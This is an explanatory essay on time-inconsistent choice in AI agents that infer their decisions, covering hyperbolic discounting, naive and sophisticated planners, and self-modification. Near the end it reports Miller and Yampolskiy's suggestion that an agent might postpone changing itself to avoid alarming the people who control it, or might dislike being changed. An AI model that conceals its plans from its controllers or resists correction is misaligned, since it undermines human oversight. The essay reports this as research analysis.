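# Time-inconsistent choice in artificial agents that construct decisions through inference

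## What it means to reverse a decision on the same grounds

An agent is time-inconsistent when it fails to carry out a plan it judged best, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists have studied this failing in people since the 1950s, mostly as a matter of impatience. Some agents keep no fixed ranking of their options and work out each choice when they need it, as a language model does when it reasons its way to a recommendation. These agents can also reach a different decision the second time for reasons that have little to do with impatience.

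Suppose a manager gives a purchasing assistant built on a language model a file on two suppliers and asks which one the company should use. On Monday, the assistant recommends supplier A because A has the better record for quality. By Friday the manager has lost the answer, so he gives the assistant the same file and asks the same question. This time it recommends B because B is cheaper and the gap in quality is small. Both arguments are reasonable and rest on facts in the file, so the manager would notice something odd only if he compared them.

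Suppose the company had instead given the assistant a list that ranked its possible suppliers, with A above B. Choosing would then mean looking up two names, and the answer could change only if somebody edited the list. An agent that infers its choices has no such list to consult. It has grounds, which are everything it derives the decision from (its evidence, goals and reasons, and its description of the options), and it has an inference procedure that takes the grounds as input and returns a choice. In symbols:

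choice = f(grounds, time, amount of thinking, chance)

An agent reverses a decision on the same grounds when f returns A over B at one time and B over A later, with no relevant change in the grounds.

The passage of time can make an agent reverse a decision on the same grounds if it weighs rewards by how far off they are, because the weights change as the rewards get closer. The amount of thinking also matters, because agents work few real decisions through to the end. A decision tree, the diagram of every choice and chance event that could follow from a first move, soon grows too large to search. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) models an agent that cuts the tree short and puts a subjective estimate in place of each branch beyond the cut. If the agent searches for longer, it cuts the tree in different places and uses different estimates, so a different first move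 can look best even though the agent has observed nothing new. Chance can also cause a reversal if the procedure draws at random. Language models usually do so when they pick each next word, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. Finally, the grounds can allow a reversal even while they stay fixed, because the reasons in them may not settle the matter, or they may include the agent's own forecast of what it will decide.

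Several ordinary changes of mind fall outside the definition. If the assistant switches to B because B cut its prices on Wednesday, it is responding to new information. If Monday's plan was to use A unless B became even cheaper, then switching to B follows that plan. If the company decides on Thursday that it cares more about emissions than about cost, the grounds have changed, because they include the company's goals. And if the assistant rates A and B exactly equal and effectively picks at random each time, it has no preference to reverse.

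One can test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one, which should then become the better option. Some choices remain unsettled after the improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other, and still cannot decide when a seventh day is added at the beach. Philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Quality and price may be incommensurable for the assistant, in which case its two answers did not come from a tie, and slightly improving one option might not settle the choice.

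The assistant made no plan on Monday for Friday, so strictly speaking it reversed a judgement but did not break a plan. If the manager had asked on Monday which order to place on Friday, the same change would also have been time-inconsistent.

### Strotz's problem

The modern discussion starts with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), in which the economist Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will follow it when all the expectations behind it have come true. He concluded that in general the person will not.

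Strotz imagined someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume between now and some final date T. He left out risk altogether, so nobody in the model ever learns anything. At date τ the person rates a path of consumption C(t) by

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings at date t, and λ is the discount function, which gives the weight a person places on a reward depending on its delay. Strotz illustrated the difference with the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If that is his birthday, he enjoys the champagne more because of the date. This effect belongs in u and is the same whether he considers it in March or in August. If he gives the champagne less weight in March only because September is far away, that effect belongs in λ, and it changes as the date approaches because λ depends on the delay from the present.

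The best plan spreads the stock so that the discount weight λ times the marginal satisfaction is the same at every date. Otherwise the person could gain by shifting a little consumption from one date to another. When the person later solves the problem again for whatever is left, the weights on the remaining dates have changed. The old plan is still best if they have all changed in the same proportion. Strotz proved that this holds for every date of reconsideration only when λ shrinks at a constant rate, λ(t) = kᵗ, which is exponential discounting. Someone who discounts this way gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1956 as in 1957, and so in 1957 keeps the division chosen a year before. With other discount functions, the person generally wants to change the plan. Strotz attributed this to applying the same discount function from a new starting point, not to an unexpected change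 of taste or new information about the future.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extended the result to artificial agents that act step by step, and allowed the discount function to change with the agent's age. Such an agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, at each age, the weights it gives to the remaining dates are all the same multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. Consistency therefore requires exponential discounting only when an agent's weights depend on delay alone. For example, an agent that values all rewards equally up to a known shutdown date, and not at all after it, is also consistent.

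### Ten now or fifteen tomorrow

Suppose an agent values a reward of size r at a delay of d days as r/(1+d), the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered 10 now or 15 a day later, the agent compares 10 with 15/2 = 7.5 and takes the 10. Five days earlier, it would have compared 10/6 = 1.67 with 15/7 = 2.14 and preferred to wait for the 15. The table compares this agent with an exponential discounter, which multiplies a reward's value by 0.6 for each day of delay.

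| Days until the 10 is due | Value of 10, hyperbolic | Value of 15, hyperbolic | Value of 10, exponential | Value of 15, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.40 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

The hyperbolic agent is indifferent one day before the 10 is due and switches to it on the day itself. Either agent prefers the 15 when waiting the extra day preserves more than two thirds of a reward's value. For the hyperbolic agent, the extra day preserves six sevenths when the 10 is five days away, but only half when the 10 is available immediately. For the exponential agent, it always preserves 0.6, so the 15 is always worth nine tenths as much as the 10. The exponential agent is less patient than the hyperbolic agent at five days, but it is consistent. With a daily factor of 0.9, it would also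 be consistent, but would always prefer the 15.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common variant, discounts exponentially but applies one extra reduction to everything that is not immediate. It produces the same kind of switch, as *It will be worth it, in the end* illustrates.

Three types of agent recur in the literature, distinguished by how they respond to their own inconsistency. A naive planner wrongly assumes that its later self will follow the present plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute chooser carries out its earlier plan even when a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

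In the example, the naive planner is confident that it will wait for the 15, so it turns down any offer to restrict its later choice and ends up with the 10. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would take the 10. Five days ahead, it would pay up to 0.48 (2.14 less 1.67) to have that option removed, and if it can't buy this restriction, it plans on getting 10. Strotz saw the same willingness to pay in people who kept money in Christmas savings clubs at poor rates of return. The resolute chooser waits for the 15 without any restriction, though whether this is rational is disputed.

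A naive agent can lose much more than the difference between 15 and 10. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only at the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, wait one step and collect 2/3, wait another and collect 3/4, and so on. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second step it can see the 3/4, so it decides to wait again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing, though each time it intends to stop at the next step. An exponential discounter in the same position waits a limited number of steps and then takes its reward. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same short horizon as the naive agent. Lattimore and Hutter add that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits. They also prove that nearly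 consistent weights lead to only small losses, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter do little harm.

### Whether the grounds are really the same

To find a reversal, one has to ask an agent about the same pair of rewards at two different times. An agent that chooses today between 10 in five days and 15 in six has to be asked again on day five, when the choice is between 10 now and 15 tomorrow. If both questions are asked today, opposite answers fit the hyperbolic pattern but don't contradict each other, because they concern different pairs of rewards.

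In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) tested whether first-year students would reverse an earlier choice. In the first week, each student chose between $100 immediately and various sums a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and various sums in five. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. Of 117 students, 56 gave the same answer as before and 61 changed it. Of the 61 who changed, 25 had answered both questions alike in the first week, so a single session would have classified them as consistent. Of the 56 who did not change, 15 had answered the two questions differently in the first week.

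Halevy explains that one-sitting tests rely on an extra assumption. Preferences are stationary if delaying both rewards by the same interval never changes their order. They are time-invariant if the agent always ranks rewards the same way by their distance from the moment of choice. They are time-consistent if the order of two dated rewards does not depend on when the agent ranks them. Any two of these properties imply the third, so a failure of stationarity shows inconsistency only if the agent's preferences are time-invariant, and many of the students' preferences were not. Only three of the 117 students exactly fitted the textbook account, in which a person follows one unchanging rule and is more impatient about immediate money than about distant money.

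However, these students may not have been deciding on the same grounds both times. About a third of those whose preferences varied over time had, on one of the two occasions, chosen the immediate $100 over every larger sum offered. Halevy interprets this as a sign that they were short of cash, and a student who has run out of money since the first week has a new reason to want some today.

*Time consistency and stationarity*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, objects to the framework itself. Schwarz considers someone who likes wine now and then but not two days running. They had no wine yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want wine today. They also know that they will drink wine in nine days' time, so they do not want any on the tenth day. When the tenth day comes, they still do not want any. Yet by Halevy's definitions their preferences have varied over time, since "wine today"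 was welcome at first and is unwelcome now. Schwarz concludes that the definitions assume each reward has a value independent of what comes before and after it, an assumption Halevy says he does not make. The wine case supports Schwarz's conclusion. It also shows that a tester who leaves the surrounding days out of the description will find reversals where there are none.

The passage of time can also be evidence. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Dasgupta and Maskin, describes a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries will probably ripen first, the blackberries are worth more, and either crop has some chance of ripening early. At first, the bird does best to watch the blackberries. Each hour in which nothing ripens uses up part of the chance of an early crop, which lowers the expected value of watching the blackberries more because an early crop of them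 would be worth more. Eventually the raspberries become the better bet, and the bird should move. The lack of ripe fruit is information that the bird gains by acting on, even though an onlooker would see it change its mind when nothing had happened.

The 10-against-15 example can be turned round in the same way. Suppose an agent does not mind waiting but fears that somebody will withdraw both offers. If the risk per day is a known constant λ, an offer survives d days with probability e^(−λd), so the agent discounts exponentially. If the agent does not know λ, it has to average the survival probability over the possible values. When its beliefs about λ have the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), the average is exactly 1/(1+kd). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits this derivation of the hyperbolic curve to Peter Sozou. With k = 1, the agent's valuations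 five days ahead are again 1.67 and 2.14.

On day five, however, this agent keeps waiting. Both offers have survived, which suggests that the risk was low all along. The chance of lasting six days, given that they have lasted five, is (1/7)/(1/6), or six sevenths, so the agent compares 10 with 15 × 6/7 = 12.86 and does not reverse. The impatient agent does reverse, even though its valuations on the first day were exactly the same. Dasgupta and Maskin raise the general objection to Sozou's model as an account of broken plans, arguing that an agent that discounts because of such a risk should grow more patient as the danger fails to appear.

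If this care about changed circumstances is taken too far, no choice will count as a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses the worry that one can make any pattern of preference look consistent by describing the options finely enough. If "A, chosen on a Monday" and "A, chosen on a Friday" are different options, for example, the purchasing assistant has never reversed a decision. One reply is to limit the differences that an agent may reasonably care about. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a way to state such limits. They represent a preference as depending on properties of the options, of the options in their context, or of the context alone, so one can state explicitly which of these may count as reasons.

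Somebody has to judge case by case which facts are "relevant" in the definition of a reversal. The day of the week is not in itself a reason to prefer one supplier to another, but it can matter when there is a deadline. Suppose the file gives A's delivery time as twelve days, and the company needs the parts two weeks from Monday. An order placed with A on Monday would arrive two days early, while one placed on Friday would arrive two days late. Switching to B on Friday for that reason would not be a reversal on the same grounds, even though the file has not changed.

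## Planners that predict their own later choices

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to predict its own later choices, because the value of its first step depends on the steps that follow. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) implemented this prediction in a short program. They wanted to infer people's preferences from their actions, even when those people give in to temptation, so they needed both a planner that predicts its later choices correctly and one that gets them wrong. The two versions of the program differ only in one function argument.

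### A choice function that calls itself

The program has two functions. The choice function C takes a situation s and a delay d and returns an action a, favouring actions with a higher expected utility EU:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

Here U is the utility of the action before discounting, and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. When α = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the best one. The second term of EU is the value of everything that follows, which depends on the next situation s′ and the next action a′. The program gets s′ from a model of the world, but it can get a′ only by calling C again. C then calls EU one step further ahead, and the two functions keep calling each other until the simulation ends. The agent takes the first step of the resulting plan, then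 repeats the whole computation with d reset to 0.

The naive planner predicts its later action a′ with C(s′, d + 1), which makes the simulated later self discount rewards by their delay from the present. The sophisticated planner uses C(s′, 0) to make the simulated self discount them by their delay from the moment it acts. The agent makes every real choice with d = 0, so only the second prediction is correct. In both versions, EU still discounts the outcome from the present, so the sophisticated planner predicts the action using its later self's weights but evaluates the result using its present ones.

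The two versions agree for an exponential discounter that always picks its best action. An extra step of delay multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so C returns the same action whatever d is. The planner can therefore drop d and use the Bellman recursion, which computes the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. A hyperbolic planner can't store one value per situation, because the value depends on how far ahead the situation lies.

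Economists' models of quasi-hyperbolic discounting have a similar structure. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the value an agent places on its future depends on what it expects its later selves to do, and each later self will again apply an extra discount to everything after its own present.

### Alice, Beth and the Donut Store

Evans and colleagues illustrated the two planners on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe and two identical branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. Alice, a naive planner, sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, which passes D2. When she gets close to D2, she goes in and eats donuts. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

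This example uses invented numbers to show how the program produces both walks. Suppose donuts are worth 10 and the cafe 24, k is 1, and both agents always pick the best action. D1 is four steps from the start and D2 is five. The cafe is eight steps away by the short route and ten by the long route. The short route reaches a corner beside D2 after four steps.

| Position | Donuts at D1 | Donuts at D2 | Cafe, short route | Cafe, long route |
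|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2.18 |
| Corner beside D2 | – | 5.00 | 4.80 | – |

When Alice simulates reaching the corner, she uses d = 4. She compares donuts at a delay of five steps (worth 1.67) with the cafe at a delay of eight (worth 2.67), and predicts that she will walk on to the cafe. When she actually reaches the corner, d is 0, so the donuts are worth 5.00 and the cafe 4.80, and she goes in for donuts. Beth's simulation calls the choice function at the corner with d = 0, so she predicts that she would choose the donuts. The short route is therefore worth only 1.67 to her at the start, and she takes the long route, which is worth 2.18.

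Alice drops her plan because she predicted her later choice wrongly. Beth predicts correctly and never drops a plan, but she still can't do what she most wants at the start, which is to take the short route to the cafe. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to D1, since 2.00 is better than 1.67. If the cafe were worth more than 25, she would correctly predict that she could walk past D2.

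Somebody who watches only one walk can easily misread it. With these numbers, Alice takes this path only if the cafe is worth between 18 and 25. She would go straight to D1 if it were worth less, and resist D2 if it were worth more. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such paths without telling them what the agent knew, people cited false beliefs (Alice might not have known that D1 was open, for instance) and ordinary preferences more often than inconsistency. Their inference program gave a similar ranking, because inconsistency explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities.

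Counting an agent's choices can also give a misleading picture of its preferences. In another test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's long route. The program inferred a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the cafe, whereas a version that didn't allow for inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split, so this agreement with the program is weak evidence that people reason the same way.

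### What "the best policy" means at the gym

Beth's situation raises the question of which of her valuations a good plan should satisfy. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a decision with only two steps to show the difficulty. An agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then go home for 0 or exercise, which gives −16 immediately and +30 in benefits one step later. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

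At the start, the plan to buy the membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. At that point, the agent values the rest of the plan after buying at −8 + 10 = +2. Once it has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

This can't happen to an exponential discounter with a daily factor γ. That agent values the whole plan at −1 plus γ times the value of the remainder, so the plan is worth starting only if the remainder will be worth finishing.

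In ordinary planning theory, an optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every situation. In the gym example, no policy meets this standard, because the policy that is best from the start is not best after the purchase. Skalse and Abate therefore define three kinds of policy, corresponding to the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents, and prove that under exponential discounting all three are optimal in the ordinary sense.

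| Policy | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises, enjoys | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | 0 |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | −1 |

The resolute policy ranks first here because the table uses the agent's starting valuation. After buying, the agent would rate going home above exercising. The naive policy is harder to defend because it scores worse than never buying under the starting valuation.

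A resolute agent also needs information about timing that the other two don't. Skalse and Abate show that it may have to act differently in the same situation depending on when it gets there, because it still applies the weights it had at the start. An agent that works out each choice afresh from its present situation can't always do this unless its grounds include a clock or a record of the original plan.

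### When the weights may change with age

The agents that avoid this conflict are those that meet the condition of Lattimore and Hutter, which is both necessary and sufficient for consistency. If w(k, t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t, each age k must have a number c(k) such that

w(k, t) = c(k) · w(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans does not change. The theorem leaves unstated that c(k) is positive, but this follows from the paper's definitions, which rule out negative weights and require at least one remaining date to have a positive weight.

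To prove the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a choice between two rewards at different dates, sized so that the agent is indifferent at the start. If the weights on those dates later change in different proportions, the agent is no longer indifferent. Slightly adjusting one reward then produces a case where the agent prefers one reward at first and the other later. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between the weights on any two remaining dates fixed, so those weights must all change by the same factor.

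The hyperbolic agent that chose between 10 and 15 fails the test. Five days before the first date, it gives the two dates weights of 1/6 and 1/7. On the first date, it gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, so the first weight has grown sixfold and the second only three and a half times. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) added arbitrary discount functions to a simulated planning agent and reproduced several of the theoretical results for exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting.

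An agent that always discounts exponentially can still be inconsistent if its discount rate changes. An agent whose daily factor is 0.6 this week and 0.9 next week now prefers 10 on a given day to 15 the day after, but next week it will prefer the 15. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents of this kind, which in effect pursue a different objective at each step. An agent that discounts hyperbolically would be consistent if it always measured delay from its first day instead of from the present, because its weight on each date would then never change.

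### Later selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter also ask what an agent should do if it knows its weights will change in a way that fails the test. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player who controls one action and judges the whole reward sequence by that step's weights.

In one example, an agent weights rewards at the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the first step, it can take a reward of 4, worth 8, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between a reward of 3 right away and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at the third step. By the first step's weights, continuing is worth 5 if the agent later takes the immediate 3 and 9 if it waits.

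A naive agent continues, expecting 9. But at the second step its weights on the second and third dates are 3 and 1, so the immediate 3 is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. It takes the 3 and ends up with 5 by its original weights. (The paper uses the first step's weights on one side of this comparison, which would make it 9 against 9. This is evidently a slip, and the conclusion stands.) An agent that works backwards from the last choice predicts that continuing leads to 5, so it takes the 8.

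Working backwards produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no player would gain by changing its own action, given what the later players will do. An endless game has no last choice to work backwards from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the value of the far future approaches zero. They solve longer and longer finite versions of the game and take a limit.

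An agent that looks only one step ahead can avoid waiting forever for a growing prize if its choices form an equilibrium, with the agent at each step treated as a separate player. There are exactly two equilibria. In one, the player at every odd step would take the prize, and in the other, the player at every even step would. In the odd-step equilibrium, the first player takes 1/2 because it expects the second to wait, which would delay the prize beyond the one step it cares about. In the even-step equilibrium, the first player waits and the second takes 2/3. Each prediction is self-fulfilling, so two agents with the same weights and options can act differently because they predict different later choices for themselves.

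Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could pick the even-step equilibrium, since it moves first and prefers 2/3. But they see the general problem of choosing among equilibria as another reason to build agents with consistent weights. The problem also arises in the three-policy framework, where Skalse and Abate prove that two sophisticated policies for the same task can have different values, and that an even mixture of them may not be sophisticated. For agents that act in continuous time, *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) notes that there are several definitions of equilibrium, which differ in how they measure a deviation and what kinds of strategy they allow.

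All this assumes that the agent knows its future weights exactly, but recent theory allows it to be uncertain about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a model of its own behaviour, combined with a model of its environment, instead of searching through future actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions alongside their observations and update both predictions by Bayes' rule. If an agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about itself and its world, its predictions converge on that truth. An agent like Alice, built this way, could learn from repeated walks that it tends to stop for donuts, and would then face Beth's problem instead of Alice's.

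### Whether a capable agent would make itself consistent

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that even a very capable agent would not necessarily be free of these problems. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare all its options, its preferences are not circular, and it takes the action it most prefers. These conditions apply to the agent's preferences at one time and do not require it to agree with its later self, any more than they require two people to agree. Exponential discounting is an additional assumption, which Paul Samuelson described as arbitrary when he introduced it in 1937.

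Miller and Yampolskiy consider where an artificial agent's preferences might come from. Designers could choose consistent preferences. An agent that copied human preferences might copy their inconsistency. If an agent's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, because most discount functions are inconsistent. This last argument is weak because a particular process of building agents could favor consistent functions even if they are a small share of the possible ones. Exponential discounting, which is consistent, is the standard assumption in artificial intelligence.

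Markets can hide an agent's time inconsistency. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. Even a very impatient agent offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow should choose the 15 and borrow against it, unless interest is above 50% a day. It may still spend the borrowed money sooner than its earlier self would have liked.

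The more serious challenge to their conclusion is that an inconsistent agent has a reason to change. At the gym, a sophisticated agent gets 0 if it leaves its later self free to choose and 1 if it can force that self to exercise, so at the start it would give up a reward of up to 1 for a way to do so. Miller and Yampolskiy accept this, and propose that the agent could modify itself by replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t periods away with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change.

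The new rule passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. A reward t periods from now lies t + m periods after the change, so the agent gives it the same weight as it did then. One step after buying the membership, m is 1 and the rest of the plan is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so the agent exercises. The modification turns a sophisticated agent into a resolute one, which needs m to track the time since the change.

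This seems to conflict with results showing that agents do not change their own goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a related theorem for agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. They imagine a chess program that discovers a command that permanently sets its utility to the maximum. If the program predicts how it would play afterwards and judges those games by its current utility function, it does not use the command, because its later self would no longer try to win.

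Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting throughout, though, and for an exponential agent, keeping its discount function is equivalent to keeping its goals. A hyperbolic agent that keeps its discount function will later apply it from a new starting point and trade off the same dates differently. It has to change the function to preserve its present goals, so the usual argument for goal preservation gives it a reason to modify itself.

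The agent has this reason only if it predicts its later choices correctly. Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which assumes that its present policy will continue whatever changes it makes to itself, so it is indifferent to those changes. Alice makes a similar error. She already expects to walk past D2, so she would see no benefit in a modification that made her do so.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an agent might nevertheless stay inconsistent, at least for a time. Its creators may have locked its utility function, which could permanently prevent it from becoming consistent, or it may dislike being changed. It may prefer to bind its later self in other ways, such as leaving that self clear instructions and too little information to risk ignoring them, although this works badly if the later self faces situations nobody foresaw. It may postpone the change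 to avoid alarming the people who control it, or because it has something more urgent to do. Finally, an agent that travels at very high speed or passes close to a black hole may have no single measure of elapsed time to use for m.

Modification is also risky for an agent that makes mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extended the theorem of Everitt and colleagues to agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Such an agent may accept a change that does harm far enough in the future, because discounting makes the harm look smaller than ε today, but the harm is no longer discounted when it arrives. The worst-case loss after t steps is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and the most the agent could ever gain, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives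 a loss of 0.01 at the first step and reaches the maximum of 10 by the 67th.

By contrast, Tětek and colleagues found that the ability to self-modify does not increase the losses of a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong exponential discount factor. Their analysis does not cover hyperbolic agents, but an error-prone agent that rewrote its discount function to become consistent would be using the same ability that allows its losses to grow.

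## Estimating delayed outcomes from noisy forecasts

Alice and the gym member knew exactly what each reward was worth to them, but they dropped their plans because they gave distant rewards less weight. An agent that cares equally about every date can also drop its plans if it has to estimate what later outcomes will be worth. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) gives the example of a driver who notices a pothole some way ahead. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 for her, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. She knows that the loss from a pothole is usually about 1, and from this distance she can't trust her impression that this one is large. On average, a driver in her position estimates the loss at 1.3, which is less than the loss from swerving, so she drives on and hits the pothole. She gives the future loss its full weight but underestimates how large it will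 be.

### From a noisy forecast to a discount curve

Suppose an outcome t days away has a true worth u, which the agent doesn't know. The agent starts with a prior belief about outcomes of this kind, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u². It then simulates the outcome and gets a signal

s = u + ε

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance V(t). The signal is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

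Bayes' rule weights the signal and the prior mean by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

estimate = [s/V(t) + μ/σ_u²] / [1/V(t) + 1/σ_u²]

Rearranging this gives

estimate = μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + V(t)/σ_u²)

The estimate therefore lies a fraction D(t) of the way from the prior mean μ to the signal. If μ is zero, the average estimate of an outcome worth u is D(t) · u. D(t) shrinks as the forecast gets noisier, so the agent appears to discount the future. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting.

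The shape of the curve depends on how the noise grows. If each extra day of delay adds the same variance σ_ε², then V(t) = σ_ε² · t and

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k = σ_ε²/σ_u²

This is the hyperbolic discount function, although the agent has no preference for earlier rewards. The parameter k is the ratio of the noise variance added per day to the variance of the prior. If all future outcomes are equally hard to simulate and only the present is clear, D(t) drops once and then stays level, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Discounting would be exponential only if the noise variance grew exponentially with delay, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistically strong.

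The choice of zero for the prior mean matters. Suppose a class of outcomes has an average value of 1 and k is 0.1. An outcome with a true value of −1 will, on average, seem worth 0 when it is ten days away and positive when it is further off. The agent might agree to it a month ahead and want to back out when it arrives. An outcome with a true value of 1/2 also looks better the further away it is.

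Gabaix and Laibson also derive a hyperbola from a limit on how much an agent can think. In this version, an outcome's value is the sum of N components, and simulating one component takes one step for each day of delay. If an outcome has 20 components, an agent limited to 40 steps can simulate all of them when the outcome is two days away, but only four when it is ten days away. At ten days, the agent therefore responds to a fifth of the components, so D(10) = 0.2.

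The curve alone doesn't identify its cause. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who mistook their agent for an impatient one and fitted a discount function to its choices would recover D(t) exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) obtains the same curve from an unknown risk of loss, as Sozou did. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* considers uncertainty about the reward itself, such as a voucher for a deli whose prices may change before the holder can use it. A better forecaster would show less of Gabaix and Laibson's as-if discounting, but would still face the risk of loss and the changing prices.

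### Ten against fifteen without impatience

Suppose that in the earlier choice between 10 and 15 a day later, these numbers are the true values of rewards that the agent has to estimate. Its prior has mean 0 and variance 100, and each day of delay adds noise with variance 100, so k is 1. The agent's average estimates then equal the hyperbolic agent's valuations, but individual estimates vary widely around them.

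| When the agent chooses | Average estimate of the 10 | Average estimate of the 15 | Chance of choosing the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | 1.67 | 2.14 | 46% |
| On the day | 10.00 | 7.50 | 69% |

Five days ahead, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 5.1, more than ten times its average, so the agent is about equally likely to choose either reward. On the day the early reward is available, the agent knows the value of that reward, 10, but still has to forecast the value of the later one, 15. Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would then choose the early reward. By their formula, only a majority would, because some agents' forecasts of the later reward would still be high enough for them to wait.

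The sophisticated planner would give up as much as 0.48 to have the 10 removed, but a patient forecaster whose estimates happened to be 1.67 and 2.14 would give up nothing. A Bayesian agent's present estimate is also its best guess of its later estimate, so it expects to know more by the time it chooses but doesn't expect to drift towards the 10. With the variances above, choosing on the day is worth 6.26 to it on average, whereas committing now to the 15 is worth 2.14, so it would need about 4.1 in compensation to give up the choice.

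Gabaix and Laibson state this prediction without qualification in their 2022 version. Their agents are "never willing to reduce their choice set" unless somebody pays them, and they attribute the reversals to "classical information acquisition, not weakness of will". They say the agents choose like naive hyperbolic discounters, who don't pay for commitment either. But experience can teach a naive agent that it needs a restriction, as with the 50-year-old they imagine, who finally realises that he has to delete the chess app from his iPad. Experience instead improves a patient forecaster's predictions, so it discounts less and still has no use for a restriction.

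An outsider who knows the true values might still want to bind the agent. The 15 is better, but the agent chooses it 54% of the time five days ahead and only 31% on the day, because by then it sees the 10 clearly but still shrinks its estimate of the 15 towards zero. Waiting improves the agent's choices on average across the pairs its prior allows for, but makes them worse for this pair.

The prediction also depends on the later forecast being at least as good as the earlier one. Gabaix and Laibson assume that each signal contains all the information in the signals before it. They also predict that an agent under cognitive load will forecast worse and seem more impatient. A patient agent that expected to be rushed on Friday, or to have forgotten Monday's analysis, could therefore have good reason to make the final decision on Monday.

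*It will be worth it, in the end* models limited foresight differently. Its agent simulates forward from the present and ignores everything beyond a horizon that depends on how much attention it has. Simulation uses up attention only from the first reward onwards, and a given stretch of time takes less attention to simulate when it is further away. The agent can therefore simulate both a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one while they are distant, but its simulation may not reach the larger one once the smaller is available immediately. The paper recommends simulating further ahead, which keeps the flexibility that a binding commitment would remove.

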